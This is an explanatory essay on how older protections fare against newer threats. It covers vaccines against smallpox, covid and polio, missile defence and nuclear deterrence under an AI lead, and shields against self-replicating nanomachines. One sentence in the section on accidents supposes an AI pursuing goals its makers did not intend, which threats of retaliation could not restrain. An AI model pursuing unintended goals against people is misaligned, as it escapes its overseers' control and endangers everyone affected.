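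Getting the vaccine to everyone took much longer than discovering it. Fresh cowpox matter soon spoiled, so vaccinators kept up a supply by passing it from arm to arm. When Spain sent the vaccine to its American colonies in 1803, the expedition took twenty-two orphan boys and infected them in turn, two at a time, so that one pair always had fresh sores. Until the 1950s, manufacturers could not mass-produce a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat.

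The share of people a campaign must vaccinate depends on how contagious the disease is. If each patient infects five others in a population with no immunity, an epidemic shrinks once more than four people in five are immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other on average. If the vaccine protects 95% of recipients, about 84% of the population must be vaccinated. The World Health Organization (WHO), which intensified its campaign in 1967, found a method that required fewer vaccinations for places where that was impossible. Its teams looked for patients and vaccinated everyone around them. Smallpox takes about twelve days to produce symptoms, and vaccination within three or four days of exposure can still prevent the disease or make it milder, so the teams could often act in time to stop it from spreading further. In eastern Nigeria, they stopped transmission with fewer than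 half the population vaccinated.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. This was 184 years after Jenner's experiment, though a vaccine had existed for almost all of that time. Smallpox was also unusually well suited to eradication because it infected only humans, its rash made patients easy to find, and the virus changed so little that vaccines based on Jenner's idea still worked nearly two centuries later.

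### When the virus changes

The coronavirus that causes covid-19 changed much faster. The first vaccines used by Western countries trained the immune system to recognise one protein, the spike, from the strain that spread in early 2020. The Omicron variant, identified in November 2021, had more than thirty changes in its spike. People whose immune memory came from these vaccines therefore faced generation N with immunity trained on an earlier generation.

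Researchers measured the remaining protection mainly with the test-negative design, which compares people with symptoms who test positive (the cases) with those who test negative (the controls). Suppose that vaccinated people outnumber unvaccinated people four to one among the controls but equal them in number among the cases. The odds of having been vaccinated are then a quarter as high among cases as among controls, so the estimated effectiveness is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Because everyone in the comparison sought a test, the design removes much of the difference between people who go to a doctor and those who don't. In Qatar, *Duration of mRNA vaccine protection against SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 and BA.2 subvariants* also matched cases with controls by sex, age group, nationality and week of the test. The estimates can still be misleading, for example if many unvaccinated people have some immunity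 because they have already had covid.

Protection against infection fell sharply with Omicron. *Using survey data to estimate the impact of the omicron variant* reports Danish results for the first month after the initial course of vaccine. The Pfizer vaccine was 86.7% effective against infection with Delta, the previous variant, and 55.2% effective against Omicron, while Moderna's was 88.2% and 36.7% effective. A recent recipient of the Pfizer vaccine therefore had about 13% of an unvaccinated person's risk of infection with Delta, but 45% of the risk with Omicron. Protection against Omicron then declined rapidly, although a Pfizer booster restored it to 54.6%.

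The same paper summarises a large English study by Andrews and colleagues (2022), which used tests from November 2021 to January 2022 to compare how well three vaccines prevented symptomatic illness. The vaccines protected less well against Omicron than against Delta, and two doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine eventually gave almost no protection against Omicron.

The results were different for severe disease. Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against Omicron and Delta hospitalisation*, linked test results to hospital records in a test-negative study. Among people aged 18 to 64 admitted through emergency care, a third dose was at best 82.4% effective against admission with Omicron. Fifteen weeks or more after the dose, effectiveness had fallen to 53.6%, so the remaining risk had grown from 18% to 46% of an unvaccinated person's. These estimates of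 effectiveness may be too low, because Omicron was so common that many patients who tested positive had come to hospital for another reason, such as a broken leg. When Stowe and colleagues counted only admissions that were more clearly due to covid, the estimates rose.

Results pooled from several countries show the same pattern. *A comprehensive analysis of the efficacy and effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines* reports that, in case–control studies, vaccines were 32.7% effective against infection with BA.1, the first widespread form of Omicron, 64.8% effective against symptomatic illness and 75.6% effective against severe illness. The last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.8% to 87.9%. Cohort studies, which follow vaccinated and unvaccinated groups over time, found a smaller difference, with effectiveness of 37.8% against infection and 53.3% against severe illness.

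The difference probably arises because immune memory protects against infection and severe disease in different ways. Preventing infection requires enough antibodies that fit the virus when it arrives. Severe disease takes longer to develop, which gives memory cells time to multiply. T cells also respond to many small fragments of the spike, most of which were the same in Omicron. Immunity to an older variant can therefore limit the harm from a newer one even when it does not prevent infection.

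Limiting the damage may not be enough for a whole country. If a vaccine prevents 80% of hospital admissions but a new variant infects five times as many people, a vaccinated population needs as many hospital beds as an unvaccinated one did under the earlier variant. Updating the vaccine also took time. Britain approved the first vaccine that included Omicron's spike in August 2022, nine months after scientists identified the variant. It used the spike from BA.1, which a later form of Omicron had already replaced.

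### When the vaccine causes the disease

The oral polio vaccine contains live polioviruses that have lost most of their ability to cause paralysis. They multiply in a child's gut, as the wild virus does, and so produce immunity there. The child also sheds them, so they can spread to other children and immunise some who never had a dose. The vaccine is cheap and needs no syringe. In 1988, when governments launched a campaign to eradicate polio, the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year. The campaign relied mainly on this vaccine, and wild polio now persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

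The vaccine's ability to spread can also make it dangerous. The weakened virus soon runs out of people to infect where most children are immune, but it can keep circulating where many are not. *Community surveillance after detection of poliovirus in the environment in London* explains that all three weakened strains can mutate into forms that paralyse. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* reports outbreaks of these forms in areas with low vaccination coverage.

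The table shows how many people were paralysed each year by wild poliovirus and by circulating strains descended from the vaccine. The figures up to 2022 come from *Polio Position 07 October 2025* (2025) by Rotary, a service organisation that helps fund the eradication campaign, and the later figures come from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026).

| Year | Wild virus | Vaccine-derived virus |
|---|---|---|
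| 2016 | 37 | 5 |
| 2017 | 22 | 96 |
| 2018 | 33 | 105 |
| 2019 | 176 | 378 |
| 2020 | 140 | 1,113 |
| 2021 | 6 | 688 |
| 2022 | 30 | 880 |
| 2023 | 12 | 529 |
| 2024 | 99 | 463 |
| 2025 | 52 | 246 |
| 2026, to 11 August | 18 | 112 |

From 2017 to 2025, vaccine-derived strains paralysed about 4,500 people, roughly eight times as many as the wild virus did. Cases have fallen since 2022, but the decline may have stopped. This year's count is 112 vaccine-derived cases, compared with WHO's count of 111 at the same point in 2025. Nigeria had 39 of this year's cases and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 27. Fewer than one infection in a hundred causes paralysis, so the virus has reached many more people than the table shows. The counts also omit children whom the vaccine paralyses directly, roughly one for every few million doses.

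Much of the increase after 2016 followed an attempt to make the vaccine safer. Poliovirus comes in three types, and wild type 2 had disappeared, so the type 2 part of the vaccine seemed to carry a risk with little benefit. In 2016 countries stopped using it in routine vaccination. Withdrawing it also proved dangerous, because vaccine-derived type 2 strains were still circulating and children born after the change had little or no gut immunity to stop them. Health workers then fought the outbreaks with a live vaccine against type 2 alone, which ended some outbreaks but started others. Rotary's figures show type 2 cases rising from two in 2016 to 1,079 in 2020.

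Countries can avoid the problem by using inactivated vaccine, an injection of killed virus that cannot mutate or spread. Britain switched to it in 2004. It protects well against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from passing through the gut and on to others. In 2026 laboratories still found vaccine-derived virus in British and Australian sewage, although neither country had a case of paralysis. Since 2021 health workers have used a redesigned oral vaccine against type 2, containing a virus that is less likely to regain its strength. Some risk remains, since *Recent emergence of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 in Senegal* reports one vaccine-derived sequence linked to the new vaccine.

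The oral vaccine was still not a mistake. Even in 2020, the worst year in the table, wild and vaccine-derived polio together paralysed over 99% fewer people than polio did in 1988. But vaccine-derived polio mostly harmed communities where vaccinators had reached too few children, so an incomplete campaign with this vaccine can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. The main remedy was to vaccinate more children in those communities.

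### A weaker version that teaches

By the time Jenner tested James Phipps with smallpox, the boy's immune system had already cleared the cowpox virus, and his immune system then dealt with the smallpox. Unlike an earth rampart, which has to be standing when the cannonball arrives, a vaccine can protect someone long after it has left the body.

An older version that fights the newer one directly must be strong or numerous enough to stop it. Its own strength hardly matters if it only serves to train another system. A killed virus cannot cause an infection, for example, but it can still make a good vaccine. The training's success depends on how closely the older version resembles the threat and whether the trained system could defeat the threat with some warning.

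That system must already exist. Vaccines often work poorly in people with severely weakened immune systems, and doctors usually avoid giving these patients live vaccines, which can make them seriously ill. Vaccination was possible only because people already had immune systems, which nobody had to invent. For most technologies, people who hope to learn from an older generation will have to build the system that does the learning.

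Vaccination also takes time. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no Western regulator approved a covid vaccine until that December. Even if AI tools shorten the design and testing of future vaccines, each recipient's body still needs a week or two to respond. Smallpox develops slowly enough for someone vaccinated after exposure to become immune in time, but covid and influenza usually do not. Immunity from vaccination cannot be copied from one adult to another, so vaccinators have to reach people individually and start again with each generation of children.

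Doctors can also fight a virus directly by injecting antibodies, taken from survivors or made in a laboratory, which act at once and help even patients who cannot make their own. Manufacturers designed several such drugs against early strains of the coronavirus. In January 2022 American regulators restricted two of them because they were very unlikely to work against Omicron. The antibodies in those drugs could not adapt, while vaccinated people still had T cells that recognised the new variant and B cells that could produce better-fitting antibodies.

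## Stopping nuclear missiles, and deterring them instead

The United States' first defence against long-range nuclear missiles grew out of Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile whose nuclear warhead could destroy a whole formation of bombers. The Army was still developing Nike Hercules in 1955 when it began to study whether a larger version, later named Nike Zeus, could stop an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A bomber took hours to reach its target, while an ICBM would take about half an hour and be travelling more than twenty times as fast when it arrived.

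An ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes. The missile then releases its warhead, which coasts through space for about twenty minutes and falls through the atmosphere in about one. While the warhead coasts, only gravity acts on it, so its path is easy to predict. Radars measure its position, and a computer calculates where an interceptor can meet it. Accuracy is the hard part, because a warhead travelling at seven kilometres a second covers 700 metres in a tenth of a second.

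Engineers in the 1950s could not guide an interceptor precisely enough to hit an incoming warhead, which was small and fast. An interceptor carrying its own nuclear warhead only had to get close. Space has no air to carry a blast wave, so the explosion would disable the enemy warhead mainly by radiation.

Zeus might have stopped a single missile, but it was easy to overwhelm. Its radars could follow only a few targets at once, and the Army calculated that if four warheads arrived within a minute, one would get through. Decoys were a bigger problem. In a vacuum, a light balloon moves the same way as a heavy warhead, and the Army estimated that it might have to fire twenty Zeus missiles to be sure of destroying one real warhead. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, cancelled the planned deployment in 1963.

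Air slows light decoys more than heavy warheads, so a defender who waits until they have fallen to about 30 kilometres can tell them apart. The defender then has two or three seconds to choose a target and fire. The Army developed a short-range missile for this job, called Sprint, which reached ten times the speed of sound and carried a small nuclear warhead. Spartan, an enlarged Zeus with a five-megaton warhead, would attack earlier, in space. New radars could track hundreds of objects at once.

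Multiple warheads then undid much of this progress. To get past Soviet defences, American engineers began putting three lighter warheads on a missile instead of one, and Soviet engineers could do the same. An attacker who adds two warheads to an existing missile needs no extra rocket or silo, but the defender needs at least two more interceptors. By one estimate, a full defence of the United States would need 7,000 Sprints and cost twenty dollars for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on attack. McNamara concluded that building it would only prompt the Soviet Union to build more missiles.

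In 1967 the government settled for a thinner system against China's much smaller force. People who lived near the planned bases objected to having nuclear interceptors in their suburbs, and in 1969 President Nixon moved the system, which he renamed Safeguard, to the countryside to protect American missile silos. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, argued that a defense of cities had to be nearly perfect, and that even a heavy one might leave 30 to 40 million people dead. A defense of silos could let many warheads through and still succeed, because it only had to save enough missiles for a devastating retaliation.

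A 1972 treaty limited each superpower to two defended sites, and a 1974 agreement cut that to one. The single American base, in North Dakota, had 30 Spartan and 70 Sprint interceptors. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, after a congressional committee had voted to close it, and shut down the following February. A hundred interceptors could do little against a Soviet force that was putting multiple warheads on its missiles, and the treaty ruled out building more. The base also depended on two large radars, which an attacker could destroy first and which the interceptors' own nuclear explosions could blind.

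### How many warheads get through

The current American system, the Ground-Based Midcourse Defense, destroys warheads by collision rather than with nuclear explosions. Each interceptor releases a small vehicle that steers itself into the warhead in space. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* reports that there are 44 of these interceptors, in Alaska and California, and predicts that an attack of even moderate size would overwhelm them.

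Suppose that each interceptor has a 55% chance of destroying its target and that the defender fires four at every warhead. If the shots are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or 4.1%. The chance of stopping a given warhead is therefore 95.9%, and the chance of stopping all of ten warheads is 0.959¹⁰, or 66%.

| Warheads | Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | Chance of stopping all | Average number that get through |
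|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 1.5% | 4.1 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | 69% | 0.4 |

With 44 interceptors, the United States could fire four at each of eleven warheads and would have none left for a twelfth. To have roughly the same odds of stopping all of 100 warheads as all of ten, it would need 17.5 times as many interceptors. Better accuracy would help more. If each interceptor had an 80% chance of stopping a warhead instead of 55%, four per warhead would stop all 100 about 85% of the time.

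These figures are too optimistic because the shots are not independent. Four interceptors fired at the same object rely on the same radars and the same guess about which object is the warhead. Suppose each warhead has a 10% chance of being mistaken for a decoy, in which case every shot at it misses. Suppose also that the interceptors hit the other warheads slightly more often, so the average hit rate stays at 55%. The chance of stopping all ten warheads then falls from 66% to 28%, and even an unlimited supply of interceptors could not raise it above 35%.

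A fault shared by every interceptor has a different effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a fault disables them all, and the average hit rate is still 55%. The chance of a perfect defence against ten warheads rises slightly, to 71%, because the failures now happen together. But there is also a 10% chance that all ten warheads arrive, which was practically impossible when the shots were independent, and the average number getting through triples. For a country that could survive one explosion but not ten, this is a much worse defence.

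Shared faults have already occurred. In December 2010, a test of a new interceptor model failed because vibration upset its guidance unit. Every interceptor of that design had the same weakness, and the military stopped accepting the model while engineers redesigned the part.

By the end of 2023, the ground-based system had hit its target in 12 of 21 intercept tests since 1999, or 57%, close to the figure assumed above. Three consecutive attempts failed between 2010 and 2013. Only two of the 21 tests used a target with the range of an ICBM, and test crews have advantages they would not have in a war, such as knowing roughly when and from where the target will come. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military spending, similarly says in Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) that the interceptors failed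 many tests that were much easier than a real attack.

Those 21 tests also span several designs, and engineers ran some of them to find faults, so the newest interceptors may do better than 57%. In 2022 the American Physical Society, an association of physicists, published an independent assessment that considered only North Korea's missiles. The society concluded that, over the following fifteen years, the system could not be expected to reliably protect against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The main reasons were that the system was vulnerable to decoys and other countermeasures and hard to expand at a reasonable cost.

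### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far more ambitious shield, soon called Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any enemy, including Russia and China. The plan includes orbiting interceptors that could hit an ICBM while its engines are still burning. At that point the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit destroys them all, and an attacker gains nothing by packing more warheads onto each missile.

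But the engines burn for only a few minutes, so an interceptor has to be nearby when they start. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so most are over the wrong place at any moment. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that engaging ten ICBMs launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites and about $720 billion over twenty years, or about $72 billion per missile. Thin air at low altitude drags satellites down, so the operators would have to replace nearly 1,600 every year. An enemy who could launch twenty missiles at once would require a much larger constellation.

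The CBO estimated that the whole system would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years and said that it still could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says it will cost $185 billion over ten years, but the two estimates are not for the same thing. According to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026), the CBO priced what the president's order asked for, and Guetlein's office has refused to tell the CBO what the Pentagon is actually building.

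In September 2026, Guetlein gave the first public details of the plan, which is much smaller than the original order called for. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, will link existing weapons to protect against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. A second stage, due in 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein has also told Congress that he will not put the space interceptors into production if they cost too much, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

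The test results so far are encouraging but are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real attack. Federal News Network reports that the military tested an early version in July 2026 and shot down every target, but it doesn't say how many targets there were. If there were three, a system that hits 55% of the time would have about a one in six chance of hitting them all. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for space interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. Guetlein has warned that the effort would probably end without extra money from Congress, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that the money was unlikely to come.

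### When both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked whether, in several kinds of conflict, a losing defence becomes strong enough to hold if both sides keep building. They found that it often does, after the build-up first makes things worse.

In their model of an invasion, the attackers secretly choose where to cross a border and the defenders have to guard all of it. Suppose there are ten crossing points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from either side, and the attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they have to overcome. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the defenders put 100 at every point. The attackers all go to one point, lose 200, and get 800 through. If each side has 2,000, the attackers get 1,200 through at two points. With 4,000 on each side, only 800 get through, and with 5,000 nobody does, because the 500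 defenders at each point can stop the 1,000 attackers who fit there. Adding soldiers equally to both sides therefore helps the attackers exploit gaps at first, but eventually gives the defenders enough soldiers to close them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern when attackers and defenders search software for flaws. It will occur, they argue, under four conditions:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can hold it.
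- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and succeeds to some extent if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Their example is a warship that fires missiles at incoming missiles. If A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits, and Q the chance that a missile reaching the ship damages it, the expected number of damaging hits is:

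Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their missiles, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. This is why the average number of warheads getting through rose from 0.4 to 4.1 in the table when both sides multiplied their weapons by ten. The trend would reverse only if the defender could fill the sky with interceptors so densely that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy each other. This obstacle must be far greater over a continent than around a ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate closely and attack one target after another, although they call even that far from certain.

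In this model, an arms race between missiles and interceptors of constant quality leaves people in cities worse off, even if the defender matches every increase. The share of warheads getting through stays the same, but the number rises, and the destruction of a city depends on the number.

### Retaliation with older weapons

To deter a nuclear attack, a country needs weapons that would survive one and strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. The weapons do not have to be new. Britain keeps its entire nuclear force on submarines, armed with a type of missile that entered service in 1990. Those missiles could not intercept anything, but an enemy with faster missiles and better radars would still have to expect to lose cities if one submarine escaped.

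With deterrence, a small failure rate works against the attacker rather than the defender. Suppose a country has 300 warheads on separate launchers, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three warheads would survive, and the chance that none would is only about 5%.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that a country could become much richer and better armed through a lead in AI and still be unable to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, they say that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run greater risks. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's,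 yet the United States cannot force Russia to give up anything that Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the wealth of North Korea, but have had little success in coercing it.

To escape this limit, the leading state would have to find and destroy its rival's weapons, prevent the order to fire them, or intercept them in flight. Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, ocean noise drowns out submarines' faint sounds, and the area to search is tens of millions of square miles. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to pick out faint signs of a submarine, but the rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing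 one would be disastrous.

China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. AI should be good at finding these trucks in satellite images, since this is a familiar kind of pattern recognition. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require equally good AI. Either country can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, and move the real ones at night or under cloud.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and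 a state could smuggle bombs into enemy territory in advance.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize that nobody can rehearse such an attack. A government cannot practise sinking every enemy submarine at once, and testing a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear network might look like the start of a war. If advisers told a president that they knew the position of every Chinese warhead, the president would have to risk the country on an untested claim.

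### Could an AI lead break deterrence?

One reply is that an attacker may not need to destroy everything. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Many academic strategists think the difference hardly matters, because no sane leader would accept either. Winter-Levy regards this as a political question with no technical answer, and he is probably right. But the reply is stronger when the attacker also has missile defences.

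In the earlier example, an average of three of the 300 warheads survive a first strike. Firing four interceptors at each survivor, each with a 55% chance of success, would have about an 88% chance of stopping them all. America's existing 44 interceptors would almost always be enough to do this, though they would be nearly useless against all 300 warheads. The old objection to Reagan's "Star Wars" therefore applies even to a shield that cannot stop a full attack, which helps explain why Russia and China object to limited American defences. The example assumes a nearly perfect first strike and independent shots, and neither is likely. But it still shows that a first strike combined with a shield is far more dangerous than either alone.

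In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could make both affordable. He thinks disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, the leading state could build huge fleets of radar satellites to detect submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads. A first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

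He illustrates the change with prices. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend a tenth as much as the attacker. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. The interceptor would then cost the same as the missile, and a defender who needed four interceptors per warhead would still pay four times as much as the attacker.

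Even a tenfold saving is ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. He examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks much of this cost can also fall, because many components are expensive mainly because of their design and testing. For example, one navigation instrument for satellites can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

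His case is also weaker for submarines than for trucks. Radar reveals a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and the laser sensors he proposes need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down. Deterrence therefore looks more reliable for a country that keeps several submarines at sea than for one that relies on a few dozen mobile launchers. Deterrence protects the many countries without nuclear weapons only if a nuclear ally is willing to defend them.

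Rapid AI progress is a more serious problem for Winter-Levy and Lalwani, as they acknowledge, because their argument relies on the threatened state having time to respond with more decoys or quieter submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Soviet Union was slow to adapt and the American navy became quite good at tracking its submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all. If AI improved within months, a rival could fall much further behind than the Soviet Union did. It would notice thousands of new satellites or ocean sensors, but it might not notice that software had suddenly become much better at analysing data the United States already had. Cyberattacks on command networks are similarly hard to see coming, and Winter-Levy considers them the most uncertain part of the question.

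However, governments adopt new technology slowly, and an attacker would still have to plan and coordinate thousands of steps without a rehearsal. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. On present evidence, older nuclear forces would probably deter a state with a moderate lead in AI, but nobody can be very confident that they would deter one whose lead grows faster than its rivals can respond.

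### Accidents and attackers with nothing to lose

Deterrence works by discouraging leaders from choosing to attack, so it cannot prevent a war that starts by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds. There was no American attack to deter, and the danger came from the Soviet Union's readiness to retaliate.

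Measures that protect a second strike can make such accidents more likely. A government that fears losing its weapons may let junior officers launch them, drive its missile trucks faster, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. These are natural responses to a rival with better AI, and governments may adopt them merely because they expect the rival to gain new capabilities soon.

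A small shield is more useful against an accidental launch than against a deliberate attack. On the assumptions used above, four interceptors would stop one stray warhead 96% of the time, and twelve would stop all three warheads from one stray missile 88% of the time. Nixon gave accidental launches as one of his reasons for building Safeguard. But a rival cannot easily tell a shield meant for accidents from one meant to stop the missiles that survive a first strike.

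A threat of retaliation cannot restrain a dictator who expects to lose power and his life anyway, or an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and does not depend on any city. If someone smuggled a bomb into a harbour, the victim might not know whom to punish, although investigators can sometimes trace a bomb from its radioactive debris. Interceptors would not help, since there would be no missile to hit. The best protection against such an attack is to guard the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

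## Shields against self-replicating nanomachines

Governments can guard plutonium because it is rare and hard to make, but they could not guard the ingredients of a weapon made from carbon, air and sunlight. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described how such a weapon might work in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines the size of bacteria or smaller, built with every atom in a chosen place, that would turn ordinary matter into copies of themselves. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could spread on the wind and destroy the living world within days. People soon called this the "gray goo" problem.

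No self-replicating nanomachine exists, and nobody knows how to build one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that carbon nanotubes and folded DNA are nanotechnology in the broad sense but don't let anyone program the manufacture of large objects with atomic precision. Peterson and colleagues estimate that this ability is decades away.

Self-replicating nanomachines may never be built. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need more "fingers" than could fit in the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that enzymes in living cells already assemble molecules precisely without fingers. Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they work in water and mostly with soft materials, and even the fastest-growing bacteria can eat only certain foods. Freitas (2000) argues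 in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take long, deliberate work to build and is very unlikely to arise by accident.

Useful factories would not need such machines either. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Its message, as Drexler (2004) summarised it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, was that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, describes a factory that Drexler designed on paper in 1992. It would sort small molecules from a prepared solution, join them into larger and larger parts over ten stages, and produce a one-kilogram object in about an hour. Such a factory could make parts for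 another, so production could still grow exponentially. But each factory would need somebody to supply the solution, power and instructions, so it could not escape and live on grass.

If Phoenix and Drexler are right, no manufacturer has a reason to build a free-living replicator, and the danger of an accident is small. Their argument doesn't apply to someone who wants a weapon. Bostrom separated the two risks in 2002, ranking deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely sudden cause of human extinction and an accident sixth.

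### Twenty hours to a million kilograms

Suppose someone releases one kilogram of replicators that double in mass every hour, roughly the pace of Drexler's factory. After 20 hours there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kilograms. A defender who responds five hours later faces 2⁵, or 32, times as much.

Freitas estimates that all living things together weigh about 5 million billion kilograms and contain enough carbon for roughly 1.2 million billion kilograms of diamond-like machines. If the replicators doubled every hour, they would reach that limit after about 50 hours. At hour 20 they would have used only a billionth of the carbon, so an outbreak would look trivial for most of its course. Better detection is therefore very valuable, because a defender who can notice an amount a thousand times smaller gains ten hours.

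Real replicators could not keep up this pace, because those in the middle of an outbreak would run out of food and only those at the edge could keep multiplying. Freitas calculates that replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, as in an accident. A planned attack could release them from 10,000 evenly spaced points, and they would then need only six hours.

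Heat is a more serious limit. According to Freitas, making a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 megajoules, or as much as burning two kilograms of petrol. The table applies his figure to the example of hourly doubling.

| Hours since release | Mass of replicators | Average heat output over the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 tonne | 28 megawatts |
| 20 | 1,000 tonnes | 29 gigawatts |
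| 25 | 34,000 tonnes | 930 gigawatts |
| 30 | 1.1 million tonnes | 30,000 gigawatts |

By hour 30 the replicators would be giving off more heat than all human energy use. They would have to slow down long before they finished, because if the last doubling took less than about twelve days, the Earth's surface would average hotter than boiling water, which would disrupt their chemistry and destroy their food. Replicators that warmed the planet by only 4°C, which Freitas considered close to what climate scientists would notice at once, would need about 20 months. He therefore recommended that satellites monitor the whole surface continuously in infrared for unexplained hot spots, at first with existing technology.

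The best evidence that an older generation could help is that satellites already find wildfires that give off tens of megawatts, so they might spot a concentrated outbreak of replicators at around hour 10. But an attacker could scatter the replicators. If they were spread over a million square kilometres, the 29 gigawatts they give off at hour 20 would add 0.03 watts to each square metre, while sunlight supplies hundreds.

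The heat estimate also depends on the replicators being wasteful. Drexler has suggested that very refined methods might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth as much. At that efficiency, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and noted that plants, after a very long evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. Freitas's limit is plausible for early replicators, but relying on it for later ones would be risky.

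Replicators that float in the air would give the least warning. Freitas imagines dust-sized machines that run on sunlight, take their carbon from carbon dioxide, and multiply until they block out the sun. If people noticed them only when sunlight had dimmed by 1%, about two days after release, total darkness would follow in three and a half hours. A monitor that could detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount would extend the warning to 14 hours. But it would have to find about five replicators in a cubic metre of air, which in a city can also hold 150 million particles of ordinary dust.

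### A shield made of the same machines

Drexler proposed defending against dangerous replicators with an "active shield", a network of machines deployed around the world in advance that would automatically detect and destroy the replicators. It would protect the living world as white blood cells protect the body. Peterson and colleagues think such a shield is much more achievable than preventing anyone from ever attempting an attack.

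Bostrom thought the weapon looked considerably easier to develop than the shield. A replicator only has to find food and copy itself in one place, while a shield has to recognise every kind of dangerous replicator, wherever it appears, without attacking bacteria or pollen. He expected governments to have trouble controlling the technology until a shield was ready, because it needed no large, conspicuous facilities.

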